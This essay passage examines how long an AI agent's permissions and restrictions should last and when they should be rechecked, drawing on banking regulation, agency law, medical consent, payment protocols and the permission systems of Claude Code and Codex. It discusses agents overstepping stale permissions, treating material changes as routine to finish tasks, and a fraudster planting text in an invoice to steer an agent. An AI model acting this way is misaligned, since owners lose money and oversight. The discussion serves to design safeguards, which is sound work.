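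The revenue figures do not carry over to agents, because a subscription seller profits when customers forget, whereas the shop's supplier is asking for money that the shop owes. But forgetting may well be a bigger problem with some permissions than with subscriptions, because an agent's permission to read the owner's mailbox doesn't appear on a monthly card statement as a subscription does.

### Ninety days at the bank

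European regulators have tried expiry on a large scale. Under EU payments law, a bank customer can let another company, such as a budgeting app or an accounting program, read her account. The law also requires strong customer authentication, meaning she must prove her identity with at least two different kinds of credential, such as a password and a code sent to her phone. The new services could hardly have survived if banks had demanded this at every access, so from September 2019 banks could skip the check for balances and recent transactions if the customer had passed it at the first access and at least every 90 days after that.

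Strictly speaking, this was an expiry date on proof of identity. A customer who wanted her accounting program to keep reading her account could still lose the connection because she had not logged in to the bank again. The program then lost access, just as it would have if her permission had lapsed.

Banks applied the rule differently, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. A customer who used one app to see accounts at several banks had to authenticate with each bank separately, on different dates. Accounting programs that fetch data while the customer is away could not work properly with banks that required her to authenticate every time.

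The UK kept the 90-day rule after leaving the EU. Duncan (2021), in *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry*, reported that firms responding to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, agreed that the rule was onerous and led many customers to drop out. Credit Connect's *FCA to scrap 90-day open banking rule* (2021) put the loss above 50%, without giving a source. These complaints came from an industry that wanted the rule gone, and the FCA lacked good figures of its own. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), the FCA declined to estimate the benefits of a change because it knew of no data from which to predict how many more customers providers would keep.

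These losses look much like the cancellations at card replacement. Economists took those cancellations as a sign that many customers had been paying for things they no longer wanted, while the open-banking industry took the drop at 90 days as a sign that the rule was driving away customers who wanted to stay. Either explanation could fit either group, since people who have lost interest and people who are put off by another login both do nothing. The industry's reading is fairly plausible, because a customer with four banks had to log in four times to keep one app. But some of those customers had surely forgotten that the app could see their accounts, and in their case the access should have lapsed.

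The EU responded by lengthening the period. The European Banking Authority (EBA) received 1,278 responses to its proposal of 180 days. Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days because they feared fraud during a longer gap. Others wanted a year or more, and others wanted no renewal at all. One respondent, in the EBA's *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, argued that banking customers normally opt in once and can easily opt out, as with direct debits. The EBA kept to 180 days. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 3 August 2022 adopted the longer period and required banks to skip the check between renewals when a customer uses one of these services, unless the bank has objective grounds to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access.

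The new period has applied since 25 July 2023, the date given in FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022). It may change again, because by July 2026 the EU had provisionally agreed on new payments legislation.

The UK separated proof of identity from renewal of permission, which the 90-day login had combined. Under the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021), the customer proves her identity to the bank once, when she first connects the service, and the service must then ask her every 90 days whether it may continue. The question can be a simple yes or no, according to PYMNTS's *New SCA Rules to Reduce Friction in Open Banking Payments*. The change came into force on 26 March 2022, and the FCA wanted banks to adopt it widely by the end of that September, according to Open Banking's *FCA updates guidance on 90-day Strong Customer Authentication* (2022).

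The UK kept a 90-day expiry on consent and dropped only the repeated identity check, although the trade press reported that the FCA was scrapping the 90-day rule. This is the better model for an agent. The shop owner's agent needs to check every few months whether she still wants the payments, but it doesn't need her to prove who she is each time.

Of the 90 responses that the FCA received on this point, only three opposed removing the old requirement. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, made one of the more careful objections. It accepted that logging in again every 90 days was too cumbersome for many people, and suggested six months or a year instead. But it still wanted banks to enforce an expiry, so that a third party would lose access to a customer's data if she did nothing. The panel also wanted banks to remind customers every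 90 days who was reading their accounts and how to stop them.

The panel's preference for the bank raises the question of who should ask for the renewal. A company whose business depends on reading the customer's data has an incentive to make "yes" the easy answer. A bank has an incentive to make it difficult, because the app may compete with it, and the respondent who favoured a single opt-in accused banks of obstructing rivals in this way. An agent that asks the shop owner to renew its own permission is in the app's position. Its developer could reduce the problem by requesting renewal on a separate settings page that the agent doesn't control and that lists what the agent has done under the permission.

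The UK rule was still in place in 2026. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), in force since March 2026, amended only the rules on contactless payments. In the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, the government repeated its commitment to revoke the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write its own rules. It also asked whether the provisions on authentication and consent need updating for payments made by AI agents. The reactions in Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures* suggest that some in the industry still want the 90-day period reviewed.

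### A year, seven years, or a few months of disuse

Other regulators have chosen longer periods for similar permissions. Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people share data held by their banks and energy companies, and a consumer's consent lasts at most 12 months. Since 2023, business customers have been able to give some consents for up to seven years. If the shop were in Australia, its owner could let an accounting program read the business account for seven years, and she might forget about the program long before the consent ended.

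In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule requiring companies that collect a customer's bank data with her permission to get a fresh authorisation every year. Without one, a company would have to stop collecting the data and, in most cases, stop using or keeping what it already had. The largest banks were due to comply with the rule from April 2026. But banks sued, the bureau decided in 2025 to reconsider the rule, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it until it had finished reconsidering. At the start of 2026, the one-year limit was still in the regulations but could not be enforced. The dispute was mostly about security and whether banks could charge for access, so it is poor evidence for or against time limits.

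The periods range from 90 days to seven years, which suggests that nothing about the permission itself determines the right one. Each is a compromise between people who worry about forgotten access and people who have to renew it.

Phones avoid some of the compromise by making expiry depend on use. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Google's phone software has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that the user has not opened for a few months. Google later extended this to older phones. Somebody who uses a map app every day never has to renew its access to her location, while a game she tried once on holiday loses its access automatically. The game can request access again if she reopens it.

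This works because opening an app is a sign that the user still wants it. But the shop's agent uses the payment permission every week whether or not the owner still remembers it, so a disuse rule that counted the agent's payments would never end the permission. The rule would have to measure the time since the owner last showed she knew about the arrangement, such as by opening the payment log or correcting an invoice.

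### Credentials and mandates that expire

Software for agents already contains many expiry dates, but most of them don't limit the principal's permission. OAuth, the standard that lets one program access a user's account on another, normally gives the program a temporary credential called an access token. The OAuth standard for these tokens, published in 2012, recommends that they last one hour or less. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, also recommends short-lived tokens, to limit the damage if one leaks.

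When a token expires, the program can usually exchange a second credential, called a refresh token, for a new one without involving the user. An agent with an hourly token could therefore renew its access 8,760 times in a year without anybody asking the owner whether she still wanted it. Hourly expiry is good protection against a thief with a stolen token, who is locked out within the hour, but it doesn't end a forgotten permission unless the refresh token also expires and the owner has to approve the next one.

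In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise distinguish lasting authority from a task record that lets an agent resume a job.

Payment protocols come closer to putting a date on the permission itself. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf. A user who won't be present to approve a purchase signs an intent mandate, a digital record of what she wants bought. In the protocol's first version, the mandate must include an expiry time. The shop owner could sign a mandate to buy packaging if the price fell below $200 before the end of January. In February, the agent would have no valid mandate, even if its notes still listed the packaging to buy.

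The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in the same month, sets similar limits on the payment credential. The user's agent passes the merchant a token that works for one checkout with that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

In both protocols, the expiry time is part of a record that someone other than the agent can check, which is a large advantage over a date in the agent's own notes. As Ding and colleagues observe, nothing inside an agent built on a language model stops it from acting on an expired permission. The agent may overlook the date, lose it in a summary or misjudge what day it is. A merchant or payment company can refuse an expired mandate without relying on the agent.

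These mandates mostly cover a particular purchase, however, while the shop owner's invoice permission is open-ended. She could give it an end date too, but she would have to choose one, and people often accept whatever date the software suggests. A developer who sets the default to "never" has in effect decided that most users' permissions will be presumed to continue.

### What a date cannot do

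A permission can stop reflecting what its owner wants long before it expires. Suppose the owner renews the invoice permission at 9:00 for another 90 days. At 9:40, she learns that the supplier has sent her damaged stock and decides to withhold payment until the supplier replaces it. An invoice from the supplier arrives at 10:00. The permission still has nearly 90 days to run, and if anything, the recent renewal makes the agent more confident than it should be that the owner wants the invoice paid.

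Coding agents can run into this within a single session. A developer tells an agent that it may wipe the test database whenever it needs a clean start, and twenty minutes later a colleague loads real customer records into that database. If the permission expired after an hour, it would still be in force. To catch every such change, permissions would have to expire before anything important could happen, and the agent would be back to asking before each action.

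An expiry date can also end a sound permission too early. If the owner has asked the agent to pay eight employees on Friday evening and its permission runs out after the fifth payment, three of them go into the weekend unpaid. Stopping there is worse than finishing, and the owner may not see the request to renew until Saturday. An agent whose access expires while it is moving the shop's website to a new host could leave customers with an incomplete site.

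Developers can avoid most cases where a permission expires partway through a job. The agent can check before it starts whether the permission will last long enough, and ask for a renewal while the owner is still available. Or the permission can allow the agent to finish anything it began before the expiry date. This second solution needs a time limit, or an agent could start a three-month job just before the permission expires and keep its access until the job is done. For a payroll run, a permission that ended when the run was complete would work better than one that ended at six o'clock, but an open-ended permission to pay a supplier has no natural end point.

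The expiry date is therefore most useful as a backstop for permissions that would otherwise have no end. It would eventually stop the payments even if the owner forgot about them, the bookkeeper never mentioned them and the agent noticed nothing wrong. It would not have stopped this week's $1,900 from going to an unfamiliar bank account if the owner had renewed the permission the day before.

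## The case for asking again only when something relevant has changed

The shop owner let her agent pay the supplier because the stock was good, the invoices were small and regular, the money went to an account she knew, and nobody else at the shop was paying the bills. While all of that stays true, her permission is as sound in week 40 as in week one. If any of it changes, the permission may immediately be out of date.

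The main argument for a change-triggered check is that the agent needs to know whether the user's reasons for giving permission still hold. It can't learn this from an expiry date, and it can learn only a little from her silence. An agent that monitored the facts behind those reasons could pay months of ordinary invoices without troubling her, then ask on the day the bank details changed.

A user can give a better answer when the agent asks because something relevant has changed. If the agent asks every month whether to keep paying a supplier, she learns nothing from the question and will probably say yes. If it tells her that this invoice has different bank details from the last six, which she may not have known, she can ring the supplier to check.

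Watching for changes also works in cases where an expiry date fails. A coding agent can check whether a test database now contains real customer records before wiping it. An agent that can read the owner's mailbox could find her complaint about damaged stock and delay paying the supplier's next invoice.

### What a human agent should realise

American law applies a similar rule to human agents. The standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its restatements aren't binding, but courts often follow them.

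Under section 2.01, a human agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way. So a belief that was reasonable in March doesn't by itself authorize him to act in May. The belief must also fit what the principal has communicated to him, so a hunch that she would be pleased is not enough.

Under section 2.02, which appears in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent's authority depends on how he reasonably understands the principal's words and aims when he decides what to do, given the circumstances he has notice of. Suppose a shop's owner has given her buyer a standing instruction to reorder toys from a certain maker, and he then reads that one of the toys has injured a child. The owner hasn't changed her instruction, but the buyer can no longer reasonably interpret it as he did before he learned of the injury.

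Under Section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the human agent should reasonably conclude that "the principal no longer would assent". The word "should" makes this an objective test, so a buyer who read about the injury and preferred not to think about it loses his authority, as does one who drew the obvious conclusion.

Section 3.06 lists the ways actual authority can end, including death, loss of capacity, agreement, revocation and changed circumstances. It doesn't list the passage of time separately, though a long enough gap could presumably count as a changed circumstance. Revocation and an individual principal's death take effect only when the human agent has notice of them. The rabbis decided both points the other way in the case of the messenger and the get.

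DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains the thinking behind these rules, which she helped to draft as the Restatement's reporter. She describes a human agent as an extension of the principal. Unlike a trustee, who may have to decide what is best for someone, a human agent carries out what the principal wants, and the principal can give new instructions at any time. The agent must therefore interpret old instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

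DeMott also describes one way an old permission keeps its force. When a human agent makes a deal with an outsider, the principal's consent serves as an advance expression of her will, and it can bind her to a deal she no longer wants. Because the buyer may still have apparent authority, the toymaker might be able to make the shop's owner pay for an order that the buyer should have known not to place after circumstances changed.

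These sections leave a gap between reasonably believing that the principal still agrees and concluding that she no longer would. Hiring a new bookkeeper falls in that gap. It doesn't show that the owner no longer wants the arrangement, so section 3.09 probably would not end the permission, but the agent has less reason than before to think that she wants it to pay the invoices itself. Under a change-triggered check, the agent must ask. That is stricter than the text of these sections, but asking takes little time when the agent can reach her so quickly.

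The Restatement is also a good guide to how the agent should ask. Section 8.06 covers a human agent who wants the principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a commission from the other side. He must tell her every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she already knows it or doesn't wish to know. The same standard makes sense for the shop's agent, even though it is not being disloyal. If it asks "Shall I pay the supplier $1,900?" and leaves out the new bank details, a yes gives it very little reason to think the owner approves of paying into the new account.

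### Why doctors ask anyway

Medical guidance combines checks for changes with a more cautious rule. *Decision making and consent*, from the UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, tells doctors to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment, and to arrange regular reviews if the treatment is ongoing. NHS England, in a text of the same title, dates the guidance from 9 November 2020.

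The council lists six situations in which a review is particularly important. Four of them would also be reasons to ask again under the rule for agents: the patient's condition has changed, some aspect of the treatment has changed, new information about benefits or risks has emerged, or the doctor has reason to think that the patient has changed her mind. The other two are that significant time has passed and that a colleague had the original conversation with the patient.

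So the guidance supports watching for changes, but not relying on them alone. A doctor must review the decision before an operation even if nothing seems to have changed, because nobody can undo an operation and the patient is usually there to ask. An agent about to do something irreversible, such as deleting the shop's customer records, is in much the same position and should probably ask the owner even if it has noticed no change. There is less reason to ask again about a weekly invoice for a modest sum.

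The item about colleagues also applies to AI agents. A doctor who was not at the first appointment has only the notes, and may not know what the patient was worried about. A subagent, or an agent working from a summary of a conversation, has the same problem.

### Fixing in advance what may change

In the technical papers on this problem, *authority* means roughly what a permission allows an agent to do at a given moment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* divides the problem into three questions. Has the agent or the task changed in a way that is relevant to this grant? If the grant still holds, how much authority should be active now? And what is the limit on authority that no evidence gathered along the way can raise?

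A "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change under which a permission stays in force. The user fixes this list when she gives the permission. Any change not on the list suspends the permission before the next protected action, even a small one.

The answer to the third question is an "effect ceiling", which is the full set of effects that the user has agreed to. Active authority can move up and down beneath it. Software may reduce that authority at any time but may increase it only on evidence of a kind specified in advance. Whatever the software proposes, the system keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

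active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The shop owner might set the ceiling at $2,500 for each of this supplier's invoices. The agent might start with a limit of $500 and move up to $2,500 after ten correct payments. If the software then proposed $4,000 because of the agent's perfect record, the active limit would stay at $2,500 unless the owner gave a new permission to raise it.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot exceed the ceiling however much the agent changes. A monitor admits an action only if the effects the agent requests fall within the active authority, which always falls within the ceiling. If the action's real effects never go beyond those requested, they fall within the ceiling too. The monitor must therefore check every protected action, be beyond the agent's control, and never underestimate what a tool does. The guarantee would fail if,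 for example, the shop's payment tool also sent the customer list to an advertiser and the monitor didn't account for this. Any authority that the agent passes to a subagent must also stay within a ceiling that the user set.

The envelope addresses a problem that the ceiling does not. If the developer moved the agent to another company's model, the ceiling would still limit each payment to $2,500, but the owner might never have agreed to let that model handle her money.

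A relevant change can also occur while the agent stays the same. When a coding agent moves from testing its work to publishing it, its model, memory and tools are the same as before, but its next action will affect other people. A system that checked only for new tools would miss this. Ending the permission whenever any part of the agent's stored state changed would catch every change in the agent itself, including many harmless ones.

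The paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often permissions go stale in this way or how often the envelope would suspend one needlessly. The ceiling is also hard to choose, because lowering it gives more protection but interrupts more useful work. The model doesn't try to infer what the user wants. It covers six kinds of change, which do not include an owner hiring a bookkeeper: changes in the agent's instructions or memory, its tools, its subagents, the stage of the task, the outside material that influences it, and its safety controls.

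### A permission that ends with the step that needed it

Sometimes an agent needs a permission for only one step in a larger job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies the access that coding agents keep after finishing the step that required it. A system called PORTICO sits between the agent and its tools and withdraws this access when the step ends.

In the main example, a programmer wants to add an optional timeout, a limit on how long a program waits, to one file and carry it through to a second. Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract that lists which files the agent can use immediately, which it may request later, what will end the extra access, and what the agent may never touch.

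1. PORTICO gives the agent the first file, the test for that file, and permission to run the test.
2. The agent tries to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract puts them off limits.
3. The agent requests the second file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues temporary credentials, called handles, for reading and editing it.
4. The agent reads and edits the second file with those handles.
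5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles, which leaves the agent with the access it had at the start.
6. The agent tries one of the old handles and PORTICO refuses it. It also refuses a second attempt to read the packaging notes.

By the last step, the agent may still remember the second file's name and contents, but it can't open the file without a new grant. The agent also can't end a step by writing that the subtask is complete. PORTICO ends a step only in response to a test that PORTICO itself ran, a signal from the program managing the work, or an instruction from an authenticated person.

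Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread material it had needed only temporarily, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other system allowed it every time. In six other cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old handle to alter files, change a project's version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other system carried them all out.

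These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they were almost inevitable because the other system could not withdraw anything. They do not show how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

The agent finished far more tasks when it could request access. On tasks that often needed extra files, the full version of PORTICO succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 21% for a version that couldn't make requests. An agent with a fixed list of permitted tools succeeded 97% of the time, but it took more actions outside the task's scope.

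An event can evidently end a permission at the wrong moment, just as a date can. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 jobs, while a system that never withdrew access completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and to agents that didn't ask again.

The method would suit the permission to advertise the spring sale better than the open-ended one to pay invoices.

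### When the evidence for trusting the agent no longer applies

The owner may have agreed to the $2,500 limit partly because the agent was good at reading invoices. Suppose its developer had tested it on 1,000 old invoices and found two mistakes. In week five, the developer replaces the model, so the test result now describes a model that the shop no longer uses.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* builds on this distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to present conditions. When something changes, the system works out which evidence no longer applies and which conclusions depended on it. It then recalculates the agent's authority under the existing policy, within whatever ceiling the principal has set. At the shop, it might cut the limit to $500 until the developer repeated the test. Likewise, the system doesn't assume that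 an agent that learns on the job should have the same authority as last month just because it has the same name and login.

Changes in the outside world also count, even when the agent itself has not changed. The paper's example is a trading agent that its developers tested under certain assumptions about how the market would behave. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the system can restrict the agent to smaller trades, require a person's approval, or let it only make recommendations.

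Many changes will not affect the result of the recalculation, and the agent then carries on without needing new approval. If the result is different, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it, but new evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit and the counter moves to 42. When the order is about to go out, the program that sends orders rejects it because its epoch is out of date, and the order needs a fresh authorisation.

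The evidence for the design comes from one prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The prototype rejected outdated orders as intended, but it could do so only because the system had observed the change. Observing such changes will be much harder in a shop than in a simulation.

### Which changes matter to the shop owner

The legal, medical and technical versions together suggest six kinds of change that an agent should watch for. The examples all concern the owner's permission to pay the supplier.

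| What has changed | Example at the shop | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The object approved | An invoice has new bank details. | Hold the payment and ask the owner to ring the supplier on a number she already has. |
| The purpose | The shop stops selling the supplier's products. | Ask whether she expects any more invoices. |
| The stakes | Invoices have risen from $300 to $2,400, or paying one would leave too little for wages. | Ask before paying, even though the invoice is under the limit. |
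| The people affected | Her brother buys half the business, so the agent is now spending his money too. | Ask whether he has agreed to the arrangement. |
| The agent's model or tools | The developer connects a faster payment service that cannot recall a transfer. | Ask before making the first payment through it. |
| The principal's situation | She hires a bookkeeper. | Ask who is responsible for the invoices now. |

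Whether a change is relevant depends on the particular permission or instruction. The end of the sale may matter a good deal to the instruction about customer emails, but it has no obvious bearing on the supplier's invoices. A workable test is whether a sensible owner who heard about the change would want to decide again. She would not want to reconsider over a new logo on the invoice or a 2% price rise, but she would over new bank details. Most suppliers who change banks are honest, but criminals who impersonate suppliers often send this kind of notice.

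The row about stakes is easy to overlook because the owner has already set a limit. She chose $2,500 when a typical invoice was $300, perhaps to avoid thinking about the occasional large order. An agent that treats every sum below the limit as equally acceptable would miss an eightfold increase.

The agent can ask about one invoice without suspending the whole arrangement. It can hold the $1,900 invoice and still pay another from the same supplier that uses the old account. When the owner confirms the new account, the agent should record it as the approved one, so that it doesn't ask the same question about next week's invoice. In week seven, it can raise both changes, the bank details and the bookkeeper, in one message.

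### Who decides what is relevant

Deciding whether a change is relevant is much harder than checking whether a date has passed, and the list of possible changes is endless. The supplier might have a new owner, or the shop's rent might have gone up. A critic could fairly say that the rule replaces the question of whether the permission still holds with one that is just as difficult.

This rule also lets the agent decide whether a change is relevant. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and stopping to ask the owner delays that. Even without meaning to deceive anyone, an agent halfway through a batch of invoices may classify a new account number as a routine update and continue. The incentive to overstep a permission is clear, but experiments are needed to show how often agents do so in practice.

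An outsider can exploit the same weakness. A fraudster can send the shop an invoice with new bank details and add that the owner already knows about the change. If the agent decides for itself whether the change is relevant, it does so after reading text written by the person who would receive the money. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* raises a similar worry about authority that changes with an agent's needs, since an attacker who has altered the agent can also alter what it appears to need.

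Human agents face this conflict too, and the Restatement still relies on their judgement. But a court can later decide whether a buyer's belief was reasonable, and the buyer knows he could lose his job. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues more broadly that organisations have long trusted employees with authority because professional duties, supervision and the prospect of punishment restrain them. Some of these restraints have no equivalent in software.

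One reply is to write down the grounds for asking again when the owner gives the permission. No invoice is waiting then, so the agent has nothing to gain from a lenient list. The owner needn't foresee much, because software can record the supplier's account number, the usual size of an invoice, the model in use and the people with access to the shop's accounts, then compare each later payment with that record. It could also ask her what would make her want to review the arrangement, and she might mention receiving damaged stock.

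Santos-Grueiro's contracts show how much this depends on what somebody writes. PORTICO enforces whatever contract it is given, so one that is too narrow blocks legitimate work and one that is too broad exposes files the agent doesn't need. Eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures on cases held back for testing, which suggests that people would not have to write each contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. The contracts also covered short coding jobs, whereas the owner's permission may last for years, and she will not think of everything on the first day.

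The other reply is to move the check outside the agent. The shop's payment program could compare account numbers and stop any transfer to an unfamiliar one, regardless of the agent's judgement. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues for this kind of control where an agent pursues a legitimate goal through workarounds that its original authority did not cover. Under this approach, whenever the task materially changes, the surrounding system decides whether to reauthorise the agent.

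The outside check must also have evidence that the agent can't produce by itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* makes this distinction for increases in authority. A record of successful work may show that an agent is reliable, but it offers no security below the ceiling if the agent can generate the record itself. Security requires evidence from another source, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh approval. At the shop, the owner's confirmation through a separate app should release the $1,900, but the agent's own note that it has "verified the new account with the supplier" should not.

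Under the paper's proposal, software can reduce authority freely but can increase it only with difficulty. Designers could apply the same asymmetry to judging whether a change is relevant. The agent could always raise a change that the outside check had missed, but it could not dismiss one that the check had flagged, which would limit the harm it could do when in a hurry.

An outside check works best on facts that a program can compare, such as account numbers, amounts and model versions. It is much less useful for detecting changes in the owner's own situation. A second AI model that isn't responsible for paying the invoice could search her mailbox for signs of a dispute. But it could misread what it found, and she may not want another program reading her mail. If she fell out with the supplier over the phone, neither the agent nor the check would find any sign of it, and the next ordinary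 invoice would be paid unless she remembered to stop it or the permission had expired.

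## Whether permissions and restrictions should last equally long

By week seven, the shop owner's permission to pay invoices and her restriction on customer emails are equally old. If the agent wrongly believes she still wants the supplier paid without checking first, $1,900 may go to a stranger's account and be lost for good. If it wrongly believes she still wants to approve every email, it asks her about a thank-you note and she tells it to go ahead. By this argument, permissions should expire quickly and restrictions should last until the owner lifts them.

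Stale restrictions are also easier to correct than stale permissions. When the agent asks about the thank-you note, the owner's answer can lift the restriction for good, whereas a stale permission gives the agent no reason to ask. An agent trained to finish tasks will probably be too quick to assume that permissions still hold and restrictions have ended. Presuming that restrictions last longer than permissions would offset some of that bias.

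### Meat, wolves and snakes

Jewish law has a rule that treats permissions and restrictions alike. In Hullin 9a, the Babylonian Talmud quotes Rav Huna, a third-century rabbi, on when people may eat an animal's meat. They must presume that the meat is forbidden while the animal is alive and after its death, until they know that someone slaughtered it properly. From then on they presume that it is permitted until they know of a defect, such as an organ that was pierced before slaughter.

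A colleague asked Rav Huna about a wolf that carried off a slaughtered animal's intestines, which came back with holes in them. The wolf had presumably made the holes, but it might have bitten through an older hole that would have made the meat forbidden. Rav Huna said people need not worry about this, because the animal had become permitted and a suspicion with an innocent explanation didn't change that.

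Rav Huna was much stricter when the doubt was about the slaughter itself. A slaughterer's knife must have no notches. If the slaughterer found a notch afterwards, Rav Huna forbade the meat, even if the man had spent the rest of the day breaking bones with the knife, because the animal's hide might have notched it just before the fatal cut. Rav Hisda permitted the meat in that case because a bone was a likely cause, and the law follows Rav Hisda.

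The new bank details are like the notched knife, because they raise a doubt about whether the owner ever permitted payment to that account. Hiring a bookkeeper is more like the wolf, because the owner clearly gave the permission and the only doubt is whether it has ended.

Rav Huna's rule requires both the agent and the owner to show that something has changed, so neither can benefit from doubt alone. An agent that wants to send the thank-you note can easily find reasons to suspect that the restriction is out of date, since the sale has ended and weeks have passed. If suspicion were enough, the agent could escape almost any restriction by waiting. An owner who regretted an ordinary payment could also say afterwards that the agent should have suspected a change and that its developer should cover the loss.

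The rule applies equally to permissions and restrictions only once someone has established a status. A living animal starts out forbidden, and likewise an agent that has never received a permission can't presume that it has one.

The Talmud also makes an exception for danger. If a bird has pecked at a fig, people must not eat the fig, because a snake may have bitten the same spot first and left venom. Rav Huna's colleague asked why people should worry about a hidden snakebite but not a hidden hole in the intestines. The answer was that venom is dangerous, and the Talmud concludes that danger calls for more caution than a ritual prohibition does.

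So even the symmetrical rule has an exception when a mistake could kill someone. This supports the concern about irreversible harm. Outdated permissions are often more dangerous than outdated restrictions, but the exception suggests that the agent should distinguish cases by what could go wrong in each.

### How Claude Code stores a yes and a no

Claude Code mostly favours restrictions. In its auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* and Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the user's choices last for very different periods:

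| What the user does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) | In later sessions in the same project, until someone removes the rule |
| Chooses "don't ask again" for file edits | Until the session ends |
| Approves a blocked action in the chat | For one action, unless the user grants a standing approval |
| States a boundary in the chat | Until the user lifts it in a later message |
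| Saves a rule that denies an action | Until someone removes the rule |

Permission for a shell command lasts longest, but it is also narrow. It might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, whereas permission to edit files covers many possible changes. Anthropic offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show the user everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule.

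The contrast is sharpest for things the user types into the chat. Suppose a developer tells the agent to wait until she has reviewed the code before putting it into service. She reads it that afternoon and says nothing. The agent may conclude that she has finished, but its own judgement doesn't lift the boundary, and the classifier should go on blocking the action until she says so. (The boundary can still disappear if compaction removes her message.)

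Her approvals cover much less. To let the agent force-push (overwrite the shared copy of a project's history), she has to name the branch, or version of the project, that it may overwrite. Saying "You can force-push" is not enough, and neither is a general request to "clean up the repo", according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. If she names the branch, the approval normally covers one force-push, and the classifier blocks the next one.

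Restrictions also take priority in saved rules. Claude Code checks rules that deny an action before rules that require asking the user, and both before rules that allow it. A more specific rule gets no priority. If a company bans every command for its cloud provider and later allows the one that lists files, that command stays blocked until someone rewrites the ban.

Claude Code also applies permissions more narrowly than bans. When a file is a link to another file, a permission applies only if it covers both the link and the file it points to, while a ban applies if it covers either.

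When a user resumes an old session, Claude Code restores restrictions more readily than permissions. Anthropic's list of what is restored doesn't include approvals she gave "for this session". That is sensible, because she gave them while watching a particular piece of work and may return weeks later to do something else. Claude Code does restore plan mode, in which the agent can research and propose changes but normally can't edit anything until she approves a plan. Plan mode is the only mode that Claude Code restores when she picks the session from a menu at launch.

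Claude Code makes an exception if a saved rule has removed the tool that the agent uses to present its plan. It starts in another mode because the agent couldn't ask to leave plan mode without that tool. In general, software shouldn't revive a restriction unless the agent has a way to ask for its removal.

One feature did recheck permissions when something changed. In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier reused its decisions about which internet addresses a command could contact. An approval lasted until new content entered the conversation, and the classifier then checked the address again. A refusal based on evaluating the request lasted for the rest of the turn (the agent's work in response to one user message), or for the whole run if the agent was unattended.

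New content is a sensible trigger for rechecking an approval, because a web page the agent has just read may contain an attacker's instructions to send data somewhere. A refusal didn't need the same recheck, since new content from a stranger is a poor reason to let the agent do more. But the refusal could still end after the user had a chance to speak, and she could clear all stored decisions by changing her permission mode or rules.

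By late November, Anthropic had moved to one-off approvals. The agent now lists the addresses that a command needs, and once the list is approved, those addresses are open to that command only. Nobody has to decide whether an old approval still holds, but each command requires another review.

Some choices in Claude Code let a permission last as long as a refusal. When the agent in auto mode first tries to read a file outside the project's folders, the user can allow or refuse it, and can make either answer permanent or apply it only this time. Reading a file usually does less damage than overwriting one, so there is less reason to make a permission expire sooner than a refusal.

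### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex also applies the strictest matching rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, if several rules match a command, one that forbids it overrides one that requires asking the user, which overrides one that allows it. But a saved permission can apply more widely than in Claude Code. When a user adds a command to the allow list from the terminal program, Codex saves it in her personal settings rather than the project's, so it can skip the prompt in future runs. A permission that made sense for a throwaway experiment could therefore still apply when she opens her employer's code. She can avoid this by approving the action for one session only.

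OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional Codex mode in which another AI agent reviews requests for approval. In this mode, a high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not fall under any ban. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. Codex also requires approval whenever an outside tool labels an action as destructive.

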